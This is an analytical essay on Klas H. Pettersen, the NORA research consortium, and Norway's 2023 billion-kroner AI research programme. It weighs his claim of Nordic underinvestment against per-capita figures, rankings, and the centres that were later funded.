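# Klas H. Pettersen's case for public funding of AI research in Norway

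## Pettersen, NORA and the money at issue

Klas H. Pettersen is a Norwegian physicist and neuroscientist. From 2019 to 2025 he headed the Norwegian Artificial Intelligence Research Consortium (NORA), a network of universities, university colleges and research institutes. In those years he argued that Norway invested less in artificial intelligence (AI) research than its Nordic neighbours. On 7 September 2023 the Norwegian government promised at least one billion Norwegian kroner (NOK) over five years for research on AI and digital technology. Norwegians call this money *KI-milliarden*, the AI billion. People could still dispute whether the sum was large enough and what it should fund.

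### Pettersen's career

Pettersen studied physics at NTNU, the technical university in Trondheim, where his master's degree focused on quantum mechanics and relativity. He then moved into computational neuroscience, which models nerve cells and brains mathematically. According to his speaker biography in Norway Summit's *Klas Pettersen*, he finished his doctorate at the Norwegian University of Life Sciences in 2007 and was a researcher there from 2008 to 2013. From 2014 to 2019 he worked at the University of Oslo's Faculty of Medicine, using methods from physics, mathematics and AI to study brain processes and brain disease. He also worked for a time as a consultant at Accenture.

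He became NORA's chief executive in 2019. In April 2025 Simula (2025) announced that he would become director of SimulaMet, a research institute in the Simula group, on 1 August. The announcement credits him with a key part in developing Norway's national AI initiatives, though praise is to be expected from a new employer. Neither biography lists any work on research economics or public budgets. He had used AI methods as a scientist, but his standing in a debate about public funding came from the NORA post.

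### What NORA is

Six universities and Simula Research Laboratory, an institute for computing research, announced NORA on 2 October 2018 in Khrono, a newspaper on higher education. The universities were Agder, Bergen, Oslo, Tromsø, OsloMet and the Norwegian University of Life Sciences. The founders said in Simula's *NORA* that the organisation's main purpose was to strengthen Norwegian research and education in AI, machine learning and robotics. They also wanted it to help members build joint projects, start companies and take part in the EU's research programmes.

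The network grew quickly. A year after the launch it had nine partners, which agreed on a common strategy, according to Simula's *NORA's 9 institutions have joined forces on AI with a new strategy*. Østfold University College's *Is your research within artificial intelligence, machine learning, and robotics?*, from June 2021, lists twelve. In a later job advertisement, NORA counted eight universities, five university colleges and four research institutes, with a secretariat of seven people.

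Under its bylaws, NORA belongs legally to the University of Oslo, which employs its staff, and is not a separate legal entity. Its main income is partners' annual fees. Large institutions pay more than small ones, but each partner has one vote at the owners' meeting, which elects the board and sets the fees. Companies and public bodies can join as associates, who may speak at the meeting but not vote. The chair of the board may not come from the University of Oslo while the university employs the staff.

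The secretariat runs a network for start-up companies and a national research school for AI, which gives doctoral students at different institutions shared seminars and courses. Research advisers at the member institutions help each other's researchers apply for grants. NORA also works with other Nordic AI centres on a journal and a conference for young researchers. Its Nordic partners include Denmark's Pioneer Centre for AI and WASP, Sweden's largest research programme.

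The bylaws also give NORA a political task. It must be a resource on AI for the Norwegian authorities and work to strengthen Norway's research policy and national AI effort. The government seems content with this arrangement. Sigrun Aasland, the minister for research and higher education, called NORA "a go-to for the government" in a speech to its annual conference (Aasland, 2026, *Tale på NORA årskonferanse for 2026*). But the institutions that make up NORA also want the state they advise to spend more on AI. When Østfold University College joined in 2021, it told its researchers that national funds for AI were not yet sufficient and that NORA aimed to influence the goals and wording of future calls for funding. This was the college's description of the network, not Pettersen's, but it gives an idea of what a member expected in return for its fee.

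### How Norway pays for AI research

Most public money for research in Norway comes from the state budget. The Ministry of Education and Research gives part of it directly to universities, which can spend it on their own priorities. Another part goes to the Research Council of Norway, the state agency that distributes most competitive research money. Most applicants to the Council's calls get nothing. The largest call under the AI billion, for national research centres, drew 122 outline proposals, according to the Council's *Hard konkurranse om KI-milliarden* (2024). Researchers then submitted 50 full applications, six of which won funding.

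AI research also received public money before 2023, including through the Council's long-term centre schemes. The chapter *Developing and leveraging AI* in the Norwegian government's 2020 national AI strategy names two such centres, BigInsight for statistics and Sirius for data access, and notes that most of the centres for research-based innovation had some activity related to AI. Companies can also deduct research costs from their tax under the Skattefunn scheme. Slides from an April 2024 meeting, published by the University of Bergen (2024), put the scheme's value to the whole information technology industry at NOK 500 million a year. AI accounts for only part of this amount.

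The best available total comes from the Research Council of Norway's *The Artificial Intelligence Initiative*. The Council expected more than 600 active AI projects in 2025, with planned spending of about NOK 1 billion that year. Spread evenly over five years, the AI billion comes to NOK 200 million a year, about a fifth of the 2025 figure, so it is much smaller than Norway's whole AI research budget.

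The larger figure also has problems, though. It covers EU-funded projects as well as the Council's own. It comes from a search of the Council's project database for two broad topics, one of which includes data analysis and the other robotics and automation, so it probably covers a lot of research that uses AI as a tool for something else. It may also include some of the AI billion, since the new centres were due to start in 2025.

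Universities also contribute their own money, sometimes to match a private gift. According to the University of Bergen, the Trond Mohn Foundation gives each of several AI projects there NOK 6 million over five years, and the university contributes at least as much. The projects have a combined budget of just over NOK 40 million for 2023 to 2028, which is small compared with the AI billion. Private foundations contribute much more to the best-known programmes in neighbouring countries. One foundation pays for most of WASP, and several share the cost of the Pioneer Centre with the Danish National Research Foundation. The Bergen example covers only one donor at one university, so it does not establish what share of Norwegian AI research private foundations pay for.

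### The announcement of 7 September 2023

The government promised in a press release to increase research on AI by "at least" one billion kroner over the next five years. The University of Bergen's *Milliardsatsing på kunstig intelligens* (2024) cites the release for the date and the sum, and the university elsewhere gives the period as 2024 to 2028. Research Professional News converted the sum to almost €87 million and reported that the Research Council would manage it.

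The government divided the research into three tracks:

- The consequences of AI and other digital technology for society. The themes include trust, democracy, ethics, the economy, legal certainty, privacy, teaching, and art and culture.
- Digital technology as a research field in itself. Besides AI this covers digital security, the next generation of information technology, new sensors and quantum technology.
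- The use of digital technology for innovation in business and the public sector, and the use of AI as a tool in other fields of research.

The second track is much wider than AI and, read literally, would have let the Council spend part of the AI billion on sensors or quantum computers. The Council's advisory expert group removed most of that latitude in November 2023, when it chose in its *1. notat fra rådgivende ekspertgruppe for KI-satsingen* to read its mandate as covering only AI and digital technologies that relate to AI or make it possible. The group also excluded large infrastructure, including computing power and the infrastructure for generative language models, but noted that some of the research would need such infrastructure to have its full effect.

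The tracks also had different starting points. *Nasjonal satsing på kunstig intelligens (KI-milliarden)* (2024), a set of University of Bergen slides for a research committee in February 2024, describes research on social consequences as a field with little money, even from the EU, and a fragmented national effort. Technology research had built up over several years of state programmes. Business already had a large and growing AI effort under existing schemes, while innovation with AI in the public sector was limited. An equal split would therefore have changed research on social consequences far more than the other tracks.

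Innovation News Network's *Artificial Intelligence research to increase in Norway with one billion kroner investment* reports two ministers' reasons for the money. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said that AI would change society in ways "we cannot control", and that Norway needed stronger research to keep the development in line with its values. Sandra Borch, then minister for research and higher education, said that Norway had a unique starting point as one of the world's most digitised countries, but needed more research and competence to put new technology to use. Støre's concern with control best fits the first track, and Borch's concern with use fits the third. Pettersen's comparison with Sweden, Denmark and Finland may have carried weight inside the ministry, but neither minister mentioned those countries' spending in this report.

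Borch's successor, Oddmund Hoel, also talked about control. When the Research Council's board decided in February 2024 to put up to NOK 850 million into new centres, he spoke of research as a way to secure "national control", according to the Research Council of Norway's *Skal opprette forskningssentre for kunstig intelligens* (2024).

It is unclear whether the billion was new money. Innovation News Network reported that the research would be funded "within the framework of the Ministry of Education". In Norwegian budgeting a framework is a spending limit, so the natural reading is that the ministry had to find the money inside its own budget. The wording doesn't make clear whether the government meant to raise that limit to make room. If it did, Norwegian research as a whole gained; otherwise, the money for AI was taken from something else in the ministry's budget, perhaps research in other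 fields. The promise to "increase" research on AI would be true in both cases.

Whether the money was new or moved from other fields hardly matters to the claim that Norway spent too little on AI compared with its neighbours, because both count equally as AI spending. But it matters a good deal to the wider question of whether the government had decided to spend more on research.

The words "at least" turned out to mean something. By June 2026 Aasland was speaking of NOK 1.3 billion for the AI centres alone.

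### Pettersen's interest in the outcome

Pettersen spoke for institutions that stood to receive this money. Fees from these institutions were NORA's main source of income, and his formal employer was the University of Oslo, one of the largest potential recipients. NORA also received grants from the Research Council itself, including one in 2020 for a yearly Nordic symposium for young AI researchers. In the University of Oslo's *NORA receives funding from Research Council of Norway* (2020), Pettersen welcomed that grant as a step towards making NORA an internationally known network. The Council now lists two national research schools under NORA's name, a general one for AI and a newer one on how AI affects the humanities and society.

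Pettersen also helped shape the AI billion as one of the thirteen members of the expert group that advised the Research Council in the autumn of 2023. The group's memo is a joint text, so his own position cannot be determined from it. The University of Bergen's *Årsrapport 2023* records that the university and NORA held a seminar in the same weeks on what Norway should do with a billion for AI.

Pettersen was not alone in this double position. Two other members of the group, Arnoldo Frigessi of the University of Oslo and Signe Riemer-Sørensen of the research institute SINTEF, went on to lead or co-lead AI centres, according to the list of winners in the Research Council of Norway's *The Norwegian government's billion-kroner investment*. In a country with few AI researchers, it would have been difficult to find thirteen people who knew the field and had nothing to gain.

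Researchers from four NORA members, the universities of Oslo and Bergen, Simula and SINTEF, lead or co-lead five of the six centres. Simula hosts one centre and takes part in two more. Its board wrote in Simula's *Annual report 2025* (2026) that the "broad mobilization" towards the government's AI effort had "paid off". SimulaMet, where Pettersen became director in August 2025, is a research partner in two of the centres.

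None of this makes his claims false, but it affects how far readers can rely on his word alone. Every member of NORA gained from a larger total, so anyone in his post would be expected to say that Norway needed to spend more, and the case has to rest on the spending figures. He had little reason to favour one member over another in dividing the money, since they competed with one another for the centres. But the members shared an interest in seeing the money go to universities and research institutes, so his views on what the state should pay for deserve more scrutiny where they favour those institutions.

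## Does Norway spend less than its neighbours?

### Pettersen's argument

Pettersen stated his view most clearly in half a sentence of *Summer Time and the Living is Easy*, a summer greeting that NORA published on 5 July 2022 and a blog later reposted. He wrote that AI was heading into a warm summer, and that companies such as Google and Facebook, governments and research funds were all spending more on it than ever.

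Pettersen compared Norway with Sweden and Denmark. In Sweden, the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation was adding 725 million Swedish kronor (SEK) to its donations to WASP, which brought its total to SEK 4.9 billion. In Denmark, the Pioneer Centre for AI had just opened with 352.4 million Danish kroner (DKK) from the Danish National Research Foundation and several private foundations. He wrote that "we have not seen investments similar to our Scandinavian neighbours here in Norway".

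The rest of the message is cheerful and lists what Norwegian researchers did have, including a Research Council grant for the national research school, a project to build shared computing resources called the Norwegian AI Cloud, and EU money for a hub to bring algorithms from universities to public bodies and small companies. Pettersen did not ask the government for anything or name a sum Norway should spend.

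Pettersen compared Norway with its neighbours again in a talk on 13 October 2023, five weeks after the government had promised the AI billion. His slides, *Status of AI in the Nordic Countries* (Pettersen, 2023), put WASP at SEK 6 billion (€560 million), with SEK 4.9 billion of it from the Wallenberg family. WASP began in 2015 and will run until at least 2031. The Danish centre had more than DKK 350 million over 13 years. He also described NORA in Norway and the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, which two universities and a research institute started, but he gave no sum for either country. He noted that Finland's government published its AI strategy in 2017, Sweden's in 2018, Denmark's in 2019 and Norway's in 2020.

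Pettersen does not seem to have made the case at greater length in any op-ed or interview in the Norwegian press, so this account rests on these two texts. Together they compare Norway's funding with Sweden's and Denmark's, but not Finland's.

Read literally, Pettersen's 2022 sentence is about large programmes dedicated to AI, and he seems to have been right about those. Norway had research centres in statistics and data access, but no large AI programme like WASP. The claim that Norway spends less on AI research overall is much stronger, and supporting it would require national totals, which he didn't give.

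### Funding per inhabitant

A fair comparison has to use funding per inhabitant per year, because Sweden has almost twice as many people as Norway and WASP's money covers many more years than the AI billion.

The €560 million for WASP on Pettersen's slides comes to about €33 million a year over the 17 calendar years from 2015 to 2031. Sweden has about 10.6 million people, so that is about €3.10 per inhabitant per year.

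Denmark keeps its krone at about 7.46 to the euro, so DKK 350 million is about €47 million. Norway's AI billion was worth almost €87 million when the government announced it.

| Programme | Total | Years | Per year | Inhabitants | Per inhabitant per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASP, Sweden | €560 million | 17 | €32.9 million | 10.6 million | €3.11 |
| Pioneer Centre, Denmark | €47 million | 13 | €3.6 million | 5.9 million | €0.61 |
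| AI billion, Norway | €87 million | 5 | €17.4 million | 5.45 million | €3.19 |

By this calculation, the AI billion roughly matches WASP and provides about five times as much as the Danish centre. The Norwegian row would have been empty in July 2022, when Pettersen wrote his message. His complaint was far more accurate then than it has been since September 2023.

Small changes in the assumptions could undo the near tie with WASP. The slides convert at about 10.7 Swedish kronor to the euro, and a weaker krona would make WASP look smaller. The programme's budget has also grown, to SEK 6.5 billion until 2031 (WASP, 2025), or about €3.40 per Swede per year at the same exchange rate. Spreading the budget evenly over 17 years is also a simplification, since a new programme usually spends less in its first years.

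A yearly average also doesn't show how long the funding lasts. Over its whole life, WASP comes to about €53 per Swede, compared with €16 per Norwegian for the AI billion. The length matters because a doctorate takes several years and a research group takes longer to build. WASP's goal is to graduate 600 PhDs and recruit 80 leading researchers. Loutfi (2026), in *Summer letter from WASP Program Director*, counted nearly 1,300 people in the WASP community, including 488 active doctoral students and 280 people who had defended their theses. After more than ten years, WASP had produced fewer than half of its planned PhDs. Norway's five years of funding will pay for roughly one generation of doctoral students, and after that the research groups will depend on money that the 2023 promise did not cover.

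A more basic problem is that the table compares single programmes, so it can't show which country spends most. WASP's budget leaves out whatever else Swedish funders spend on AI, and the Pioneer Centre is one centre in a country with several research universities. A country could spend heavily on AI through ordinary grants and have no flagship programme.

### Private money and public money

WASP is also weak evidence of what the Swedish state spends. More than four fifths of its SEK 6 billion is Wallenberg money. Even if taxpayers provided all of the remaining SEK 1.1 billion, the public share would be less than €0.60 per Swede per year, against €3.19 per Norwegian for the AI billion. Four of the Danish centre's five funders are also private: the Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg, Villum and Lundbeck foundations. Pettersen named all of these donors, but his examples show Swedish and Danish philanthropists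 outspending Norwegian ones, and provide very little evidence about government spending.

Whether to count private funding depends on the purpose of the comparison. It should count if the worry is that Norwegian researchers have less to work with than their Swedish competitors, because a doctoral student in Linköping can do the same work with a private grant as with a public one. But only public funding is relevant to the charge that the Norwegian government neglects AI research compared with other Nordic governments.

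The two can be combined into a better argument for public spending than the one Pettersen made. Norway has fewer large foundations that pay for research, so its researchers depend more on the public budget. To give them the same resources, the Norwegian state would have to pay for things that a foundation pays for in Sweden. According to the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *New Initiative Aims to Give Sweden Its Own Large-Scale AI Language Model* (2026), the foundation gave SEK 2.5 billion to Swedish research and education in 2025. That one year's giving was more than two and a half times the AI billion, though it covered medicine and the natural sciences as well as technology.

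This argument's weakness is that it assumes the Swedish level is the right one. The Wallenberg foundation chose to put a lot of its money into AI. A Norwegian minister who matched that spending would be taking money from other research or other public services, and would need a reason beyond the Swedish foundation's example.

### National totals

The closest figure to a Norwegian total is the Research Council of Norway's, which is about NOK 1 billion for 2025, or about NOK 180 (€16) per inhabitant. The figure comes from a broad search, but it still makes it hard to argue that Norway had no serious AI research effort outside the new programme. NTNU's *AI for Ocean and Health* likewise says the Research Council has invested "billions" in AI research over the years, and that the AI billion is only the latest part.

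NOK 1 billion a year is more than two and a half times WASP's yearly average, but this compares everything the Council could find in its database with a single Swedish programme. A proper test would apply the same search terms to Swedish, Danish and Finnish grants, and neither Pettersen nor the Council offers one.

One source, the Global AI Index, claims to compare public spending across all four countries. This ranking by the British news company Tortoise estimates how much public money each government dedicated to AI in 2023. IKT-Norge's *Kappløpet på kunstig intelligens i Norden* (2024) reproduces the estimates: $468 million in Norway, $216 million in Finland, $131 million in Denmark and $57 million in Sweden. Norway's lead is larger per inhabitant, at about $86 against $39 in Finland, $22 in Denmark and $5 in Sweden.

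These figures are hard to take at face value, though they appear to contradict the idea that the Norwegian state spends less. $468 million is almost NOK 5 billion at the exchange rate of the time, nearly five times the Research Council's figure for 2025, so much of it must be something other than research grants, or must include money promised for several years. NyAnalyse, the consultancy that prepared the comparison, suggests that Norway may rank first because it has many public AI projects, many of them in health care, where projects tend to be complex. A hospital that buys software to read X-rays is spending public money on AI, but not on the research Pettersen wanted the state to fund.

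The Swedish figure, by contrast, looks oddly low for the Nordic country with the most AI research. Even so, the only estimate of public money that covers all four countries is evidence against the claim that Norway underinvests.

### The IKT-Norge rankings

The report by IKT-Norge, the trade association for Norway's information technology companies, is better known for its overall ranking than for its spending figures. In May 2024 it ranked Sweden first, Finland second, Norway third and Denmark fourth. The 2025 edition ranked Finland first and Norway last. Neither ranking measures research funding, although someone could quote either as evidence that Norway had fallen behind.

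NyAnalyse used 27 indicators in five areas: infrastructure, research and development, business, the public sector and the population. For each indicator, it gave the best country four points and the worst country one point, then added up the points within each area. Several indicators are only distantly related to research, such as electricity production, download speeds, and the share of women among people who list AI skills on LinkedIn.

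The scoring also doesn't reflect the size of the differences. Between 2019 and 2023, Sweden produced about 10,000 more AI publications than Norway, and Norway produced 141 more than Denmark, but each gap is worth one point. Norway finished two points ahead of Denmark in the overall 2024 ranking.

Norway's fall to last place in NyAnalyse's 2025 ranking also does not show that funding fell. Norway remained first on public money for AI, but dropped from first to third on download speed. NyAnalyse also added supercomputers to the infrastructure indicators, counted public AI projects more strictly and defined AI publications more narrowly.

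The figures behind the ranking are more useful, especially when adjusted for population. In the table below, the per-head figures for the broad publication count and for patents come directly from the 2024 edition. The other per-head figures are the report's totals divided by the same populations.

| | Sweden | Norway | Denmark | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications, 2019–2023 | 34,387 | 24,254 | 24,113 | 20,810 |
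| Per 10,000 inhabitants | 32.5 | 44.5 | 40.9 | 37.6 |
| AI publications, 2020–2024, narrower definition | 4,426 | 3,028 | 2,941 | 3,189 |
| Per 10,000 inhabitants | 4.2 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| AI patents granted, 2017–2023 | 285 | 22 | 111 | 257 |
| Per 100,000 inhabitants | 2.7 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Public money for AI, 2023 | $57 million | $468 million | $131 million | $216 million |
| Per inhabitant | $5 | $86 | $22 | $39 |

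Sweden has the most publications in total but the fewest per inhabitant, while Norway has the most per inhabitant. Norway also does well on frequently cited work. The 2024 edition counts publications cited at least one and a half times as often as the world average for their field and year. Norway had 2,086 of these and Sweden 2,587, which puts Norway well ahead of Sweden and slightly ahead of Finland per inhabitant.

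The narrower definition cuts the counts to about an eighth and puts Finland ahead of Norway, so Norway ranks first only when a lot of borderline AI work is included. Norway leads Sweden and Denmark under both definitions.

NyAnalyse defends comparing total spending by arguing that the best performers in AI tend to dominate the market, so a country succeeds through top expertise rather than a good average. That is a reasonable point about companies, and perhaps about laboratories that need very expensive computers. But it is a poor reason to ignore population when measuring a country's effort, because Norway, with five and a half million people, would have to spend twice as much per person as Sweden to be counted as equal.

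Publication counts don't measure spending either. A high count could mean that Norway funds AI research well, that its researchers produce a lot with little funding, or that they publish more papers for the same amount of work. But it does rule out a research community so underfunded that it produces much less than its neighbours. Pettersen himself took pride in how much the Norwegian community had achieved "in such a short time".

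The patent figures are much worse for Norway. Finland has more than eleven times as many AI patents per inhabitant. In 2024, 21 per cent of Norwegian companies used at least one type of AI technology, against 28 per cent in Denmark. Two months before Pettersen's summer message, Timmermans (2022) argued in *The State of Norwegian AI*, written for the Norwegian School of Economics, that Europe, including Norway, was struggling to turn AI research into products and services that companies could sell. More research money might help with that, but it is not obviously what is missing.

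The education figures support Pettersen's case more strongly. In the 2024 edition, Norway had the fewest bachelor's and master's programmes with AI on the curriculum, and its three best universities for AI ranked 306th in the world on average, compared with 162nd for Sweden's. A long programme with its own graduate school, like WASP, is one way to close such a gap.

### Newer investments

Both Norway and Sweden have expanded their AI efforts since Pettersen's talk. In February 2026 the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation announced that WASP would pay up to SEK 30 million, possibly rising to SEK 40 million, towards a large Swedish language model. Eight universities are taking part, and publishers and news organisations are contributing text. The researchers will train the model on Berzelius, a supercomputer at Linköping University that the foundation also paid for.

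Norway is using public money to build its own language model. The Norwegian Government's *Japanese/Norwegian B2B conference on industrial AI*, a speech from 2026, mentions the model alongside the six AI centres and Olivia, a supercomputer with 17 times the country's previous computing capacity. The speaker said that Norway had "put the billions to work" but did not say how much went to each. Before Olivia, Norway lagged its neighbours in computing. In November 2024 its best machine ranked 156th in the world, while Finland's LUMI ranked 8th, Denmark's Gefion 21st and Sweden's best 59th.

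Sweden has been having the same debate. In December 2023 its government appointed an AI Commission to propose ways to strengthen the development and use of AI. NAISS's *The AI Commission* reported the result under a headline about Sweden "falling behind" and urgently needing huge investments. NAISS runs supercomputers for Swedish researchers and was then trying to bring an EU-backed computing centre to the country, so, like NORA, it had something to gain. Erik Lindahl, speaking for NAISS, said it agreed entirely with the commission's conclusions.

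## What the AI billion should pay for

### Pettersen's own priorities

Pettersen does not seem to have published a reaction to the promise of the AI billion or an opinion on the centres it later paid for. The nearest dated statement is a question about priorities that he left unanswered in his October 2023 talk. Under the heading "The Nordic Region in 2030", he asked how AI could make the Nordic countries more competitive "without compromising individual rights".

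Few people in the Norwegian debate would have objected to either half of that question. Competitiveness fits the government's innovation track, and individual rights fit the track on social consequences. But anyone dividing the money would have needed to know which of the two he considered more important, and by how much.

He went on to quote Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, from a US Senate hearing on 19 September. LeCun compared AI with the microprocessor and the internet. He argued that industry should be able to build on an open-source base model, though he accepted that some models would stay closed. Meta was giving away its own models at the time, so LeCun was also defending his employer's strategy. Pettersen's slides contain no comment on the quotation, and he may have included it only to start a discussion. If he agreed with LeCun, that would matter for the budget, because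 researchers who start from a free base model don't have to pay to train one.

A short statement about bias and social benefit may also be Pettersen's. CLAIRE, a European network of AI laboratories whose Oslo office NORA hosts, prints it without a name, but directly above his portrait. The speaker wants better ways for disciplines to work together and warns that algorithms may reflect "our values and biases". The statement is older than the AI billion, since CLAIRE lists a November 2022 meeting as still to come, and it is too general to show how a budget should be divided.

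The fullest text with Pettersen's name on it is the joint memo that the Research Council's expert group delivered on 15 November 2023. He was willing to sign it, but it may not fully reflect his own views.

### Building AI or studying its effects

Others were more specific, and they disagreed most about how far Norway should try to develop AI itself. Morten Irgens, a co-founder of NORA, was a senior adviser at Oslo Metropolitan University (OsloMet), where Christen Krogh was rector. In *Hva vil egentlig regjeringen vil bruke KI-milliarden på*, the two welcomed any increase in national competence but feared that the government would put too little weight on taking part in developing the technology. They also thought it might underestimate the complexity and the cost. They saw a risk that the effort would follow the national AI strategy of January 2020, which they thought had already failed,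 and they did not think it looked focused on AI.

Their worry about technology has a good argument behind it. People who have trained models know how they fail, can check a supplier's claims and can teach students to do the same, while people who only study finished systems see only as much as the supplier allows. A country needs years to build that knowledge. Irgens had made the point in a quotation on CLAIRE's website, where he said that the best way to meet the future was to create it and added, "Let us not leave that to others."

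The best reply is that Norway can't rely on other countries for research on Norway. Researchers in Oslo can read about a better training method as soon as someone in California publishes it, but nobody in California is likely to study what AI does to Norwegian courts or schools. The expert group that advised the Research Council of Norway also noted that the training data of large models contained little Norwegian material, and it asked for research on how AI affects Norwegian and Sami language and culture.

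The group also called for a "radical transformation" of AI technology, which it thought immature and often opaque. It wanted researchers to make AI more accurate and easier to explain, find ways to measure how uncertain its answers are, and get similar results from smaller models that use less data and energy. This last aim partly answers the worry about cost, since a small country can do good research on efficient models without outspending the largest companies. But the group's advice left out computing power and other large infrastructure, so Irgens and Krogh were right that the billion would not cover the full cost of taking part.

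Their complaint about the 2020 strategy also has some merit. According to Pettersen's slides, the strategy's priority areas were health, the seas and oceans, public administration, energy and mobility. The expert group listed health, clean energy, aquaculture and the maritime industries as fields where Norway had or could develop strong industries. It added the public sector and transport as areas where Norway needed its own knowledge. The group did not think the strategy's problems came from its choice of fields.

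SINTEF's *It's about time we looked into other aspects of AI*, published in the newspaper Aftenposten on 1 November 2023, argued instead that the direction of technology development mattered more than how much of the money it received. Language models learn from text, which contains its authors' perceptions and mistakes. SINTEF wanted models that learn from sensors and that combine machine learning with equations for known physical laws.

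Its example was a hydropower turbine. Operators replace turbines early for safety, and a model that predicted wear accurately would let them wait until replacement was necessary. Turbines seldom fail, so a purely statistical model would have few failures to learn from. A hybrid model makes sense here because the physics can make up for some of the missing data.

SINTEF also dismissed language models as "stochastic parrots" that would never solve the world's health and climate problems. SINTEF underestimated how useful they would become, but the case for hybrid models doesn't depend on that dismissal. SINTEF also had its own interest in hybrid models, since it does applied research for companies that own turbines and factories.

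Tor W. Andreassen, a professor of innovation at the Norwegian School of Economics, and Yngvar Ugland, who headed a technology lab at the bank DNB, asked in *How to best spend one billion on AI* (2023) whether Norway should research the development of AI or how businesses could best benefit from it. They were more interested in the businesses, and warned against "innovation myopia", in which managers use AI only to make the same products more cheaply and lose out to bolder competitors. They pointed to Norwegian companies such as Cognite, which makes digital copies of industrial plants, and AutoStore, which makes warehouse robots, as examples to follow.

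The strongest evidence for their view is Norway's poor record on AI patents. But most of the article is advice to managers. It doesn't explain how a researcher with a grant would make companies bolder, and its examples succeeded before the AI billion existed.

The expert group quietly disagreed with them on this point. It included innovation in its advice and wanted research on how AI changes work processes and organisations. But it assumed that other programmes would pay for most industry-specific applications and most innovation projects, so a company with a bold product idea would usually have to seek funding elsewhere.

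The group declined to choose between technology and its effects by ranking the three tracks. When Tanja Storsul was appointed to lead the group, she called all three "crucial and closely interconnected", according to OsloMet's *Tanja Storsul to lead AI Expert Group*. The group argued that each track needed the others. Research on explainable AI, for example, needs lawyers who know what a court must be able to explain, and computer scientists who can build a system that provides the explanation. The group also noted that groundbreaking research is not always interdisciplinary, and asked for some specialised work within single fields.

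Refusing to choose between the tracks was also the easy course. The Research Council had asked the public which track should come first and received more than 110 written submissions. Nearly 50 came from universities and university colleges, and eleven units at the University of Bergen alone wrote separately. According to that university's summary, preferences were fairly even across the tracks, with a slight lean towards social consequences. The memo reads as if it was written to satisfy everyone who responded. It describes the list of research needs on social consequences as inexhaustible and names so many themes that almost any applicant could find support in it.

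### A few centres or many projects

At a seminar in November 2023, Storsul put the Research Council's existing AI funding at NOK 700 million a year, which the new money would raise to NOK 900 million (Research Council, *Frukostseminar om KI-satsinga med den rådgivande ekspertgruppa til Forskningsrådet*, 2023, slides). Anne Kjersti Fahlvik's *KI-milliarden* (2024) showed that this funding had been NOK 200 million in 2019. Annual AI funding through the Council's ordinary schemes had therefore grown by NOK 500 million in four years, two and a half times the NOK 200 million a year that the AI billion would add.

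The expert group therefore wrote that the billion alone could do little, but could set a direction for other research and attract funding from other sources. It hoped that by 2030 Norwegian researchers would have helped solve a major scientific problem with AI, and that people abroad would see Norway as a leading AI country in selected fields.

In December 2023 the Council still planned to divide most of the money among separate calls for applications. An internal memo from the University of Bergen gives approximate amounts for the first phase:

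| Purpose | NOK million |
|---|---|
| Social consequences | 260 |
| Innovation | 260 |
| Technology, especially digital security and new technologies | 200 |
| Doctoral and postdoctoral posts across the tracks | 100 |
| Events and networking | 10 |

The plan would have divided the money into many grants of different sizes. Social scientists and humanities researchers would have received at least 40 per cent of the money for posts, which would have guaranteed a share for work on social consequences. The innovation money included NOK 10 million for a pool of researchers who would each spend 50 hours helping a company or public body with a problem.

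Two months later the Council had dropped it. On 7 February 2024 its board decided to spend most of the billion, up to NOK 850 million, on four to six centres lasting five years each. The board had already asked for more concentration in December. The expert group's second report, from 20 December, described a set of centres as one of several possible approaches, according to UiB's *Nasjonal satsing på kunstig intelligens* (2024).

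Gunnar Bovim, who chaired the board, said the decision built on the group's recommendations. According to the Research Council of Norway, he listed a clear direction, cooperation across fields and borders, a close connection between the tracks, a budget that could grow, and a quick start combined with long-term work. Most of these would have suited many kinds of funding. The budget that could grow best supports funding centres, because a large centre can ask companies and public bodies to contribute. The Council expected cash from partners, and Fahlvik told prospective applicants that "the billion must grow".

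Centres also suited research on social consequences, where small groups were scattered across many institutions. The strongest argument for the decision seems to be that the Council was already paying for hundreds of ordinary AI projects, so another set of them would have changed little.

Concentrating the money had drawbacks. A centre scheme makes a few large bets, and Andreassen and Ugland's case for boldness could just as well support many small ones. Most applicants also do a lot of work and get no funding, and the balance between the tracks depends on which applications happen to be best.

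Petra Nilsson-Andersen had the opposite worry. In *Et skip for forskning og samarbeid* (2024), an issue of the research policy journal Forskningspolitikk, she warned that too many centres of excellence could weaken a concentrated national effort. She described AI Sweden, a single national centre for applied AI with more than 120 partners, as a somewhat different path. It is less clear how many centres she would consider too many, because in the same article she welcomed the Council's plan for at least eight new centres for research-based innovation. She also thought Norway's funding modest by international standards, citing €5 billion for AI research in Germany.

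### How the Council chose the centres

The Council tried to avoid a strict division between building AI and studying it. Each centre had to cover at least two of the three tracks, and the centres together had to cover all three. Each centre could receive NOK 75 million to 200 million. Companies and public bodies could submit outlines, but only research organisations could submit full applications, so Pettersen's members were well placed. The Council published summaries of the outlines so that groups could find each other and merge, and arranged for potential applicants to meet at NORA's annual conference in June 2024.

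According to the Research Council of Norway, 30 per cent of the 122 outlines researchers submitted that month started from technology and 20 per cent from social consequences. The council gave no percentage for innovation. The earlier consultation, by contrast, had leaned slightly towards social consequences.

More than 600 organisations stood behind the 50 full applications. In June 2025 the Council named six winners, which the Research Council of Norway describes as follows:

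| Centre | Led by | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI Centre for the Empowerment of Human Learning | University of Bergen and NTNU | How people and machines can learn together, in schools and at work |
| Norwegian Centre for Trustworthy AI | University of Oslo | Accurate, fair and understandable AI for policy, health and justice |
| Center for AI & Creativity | University of Oslo | How AI helps and challenges creative work, including copyright |
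| Norwegian Centre for Embodied AI | NTNU | AI that can control many kinds of robots |
| Norwegian Centre for Sustainable, Risk-averse and Ethical AI | Simula | Efficient and robust AI, with uses in finance, energy and climate |
| Norwegian Centre on AI for Decisions | NTNU and SINTEF | Decision support based on sensor data from industry and infrastructure |

Another member of the expert group had a stake in this result. Olav Lysne, Pettersen's predecessor at SimulaMet, was still its director when the Council announced the winners. These included SimulaMet's partners in the centres for creativity and decisions.

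### What the money came to

The six centres can receive up to NOK 200 million each, or NOK 1.2 billion in total, compared with the NOK 850 million the board had planned in February 2024. In June 2026 Aasland gave a higher figure of NOK 1.3 billion, but did not break it down.

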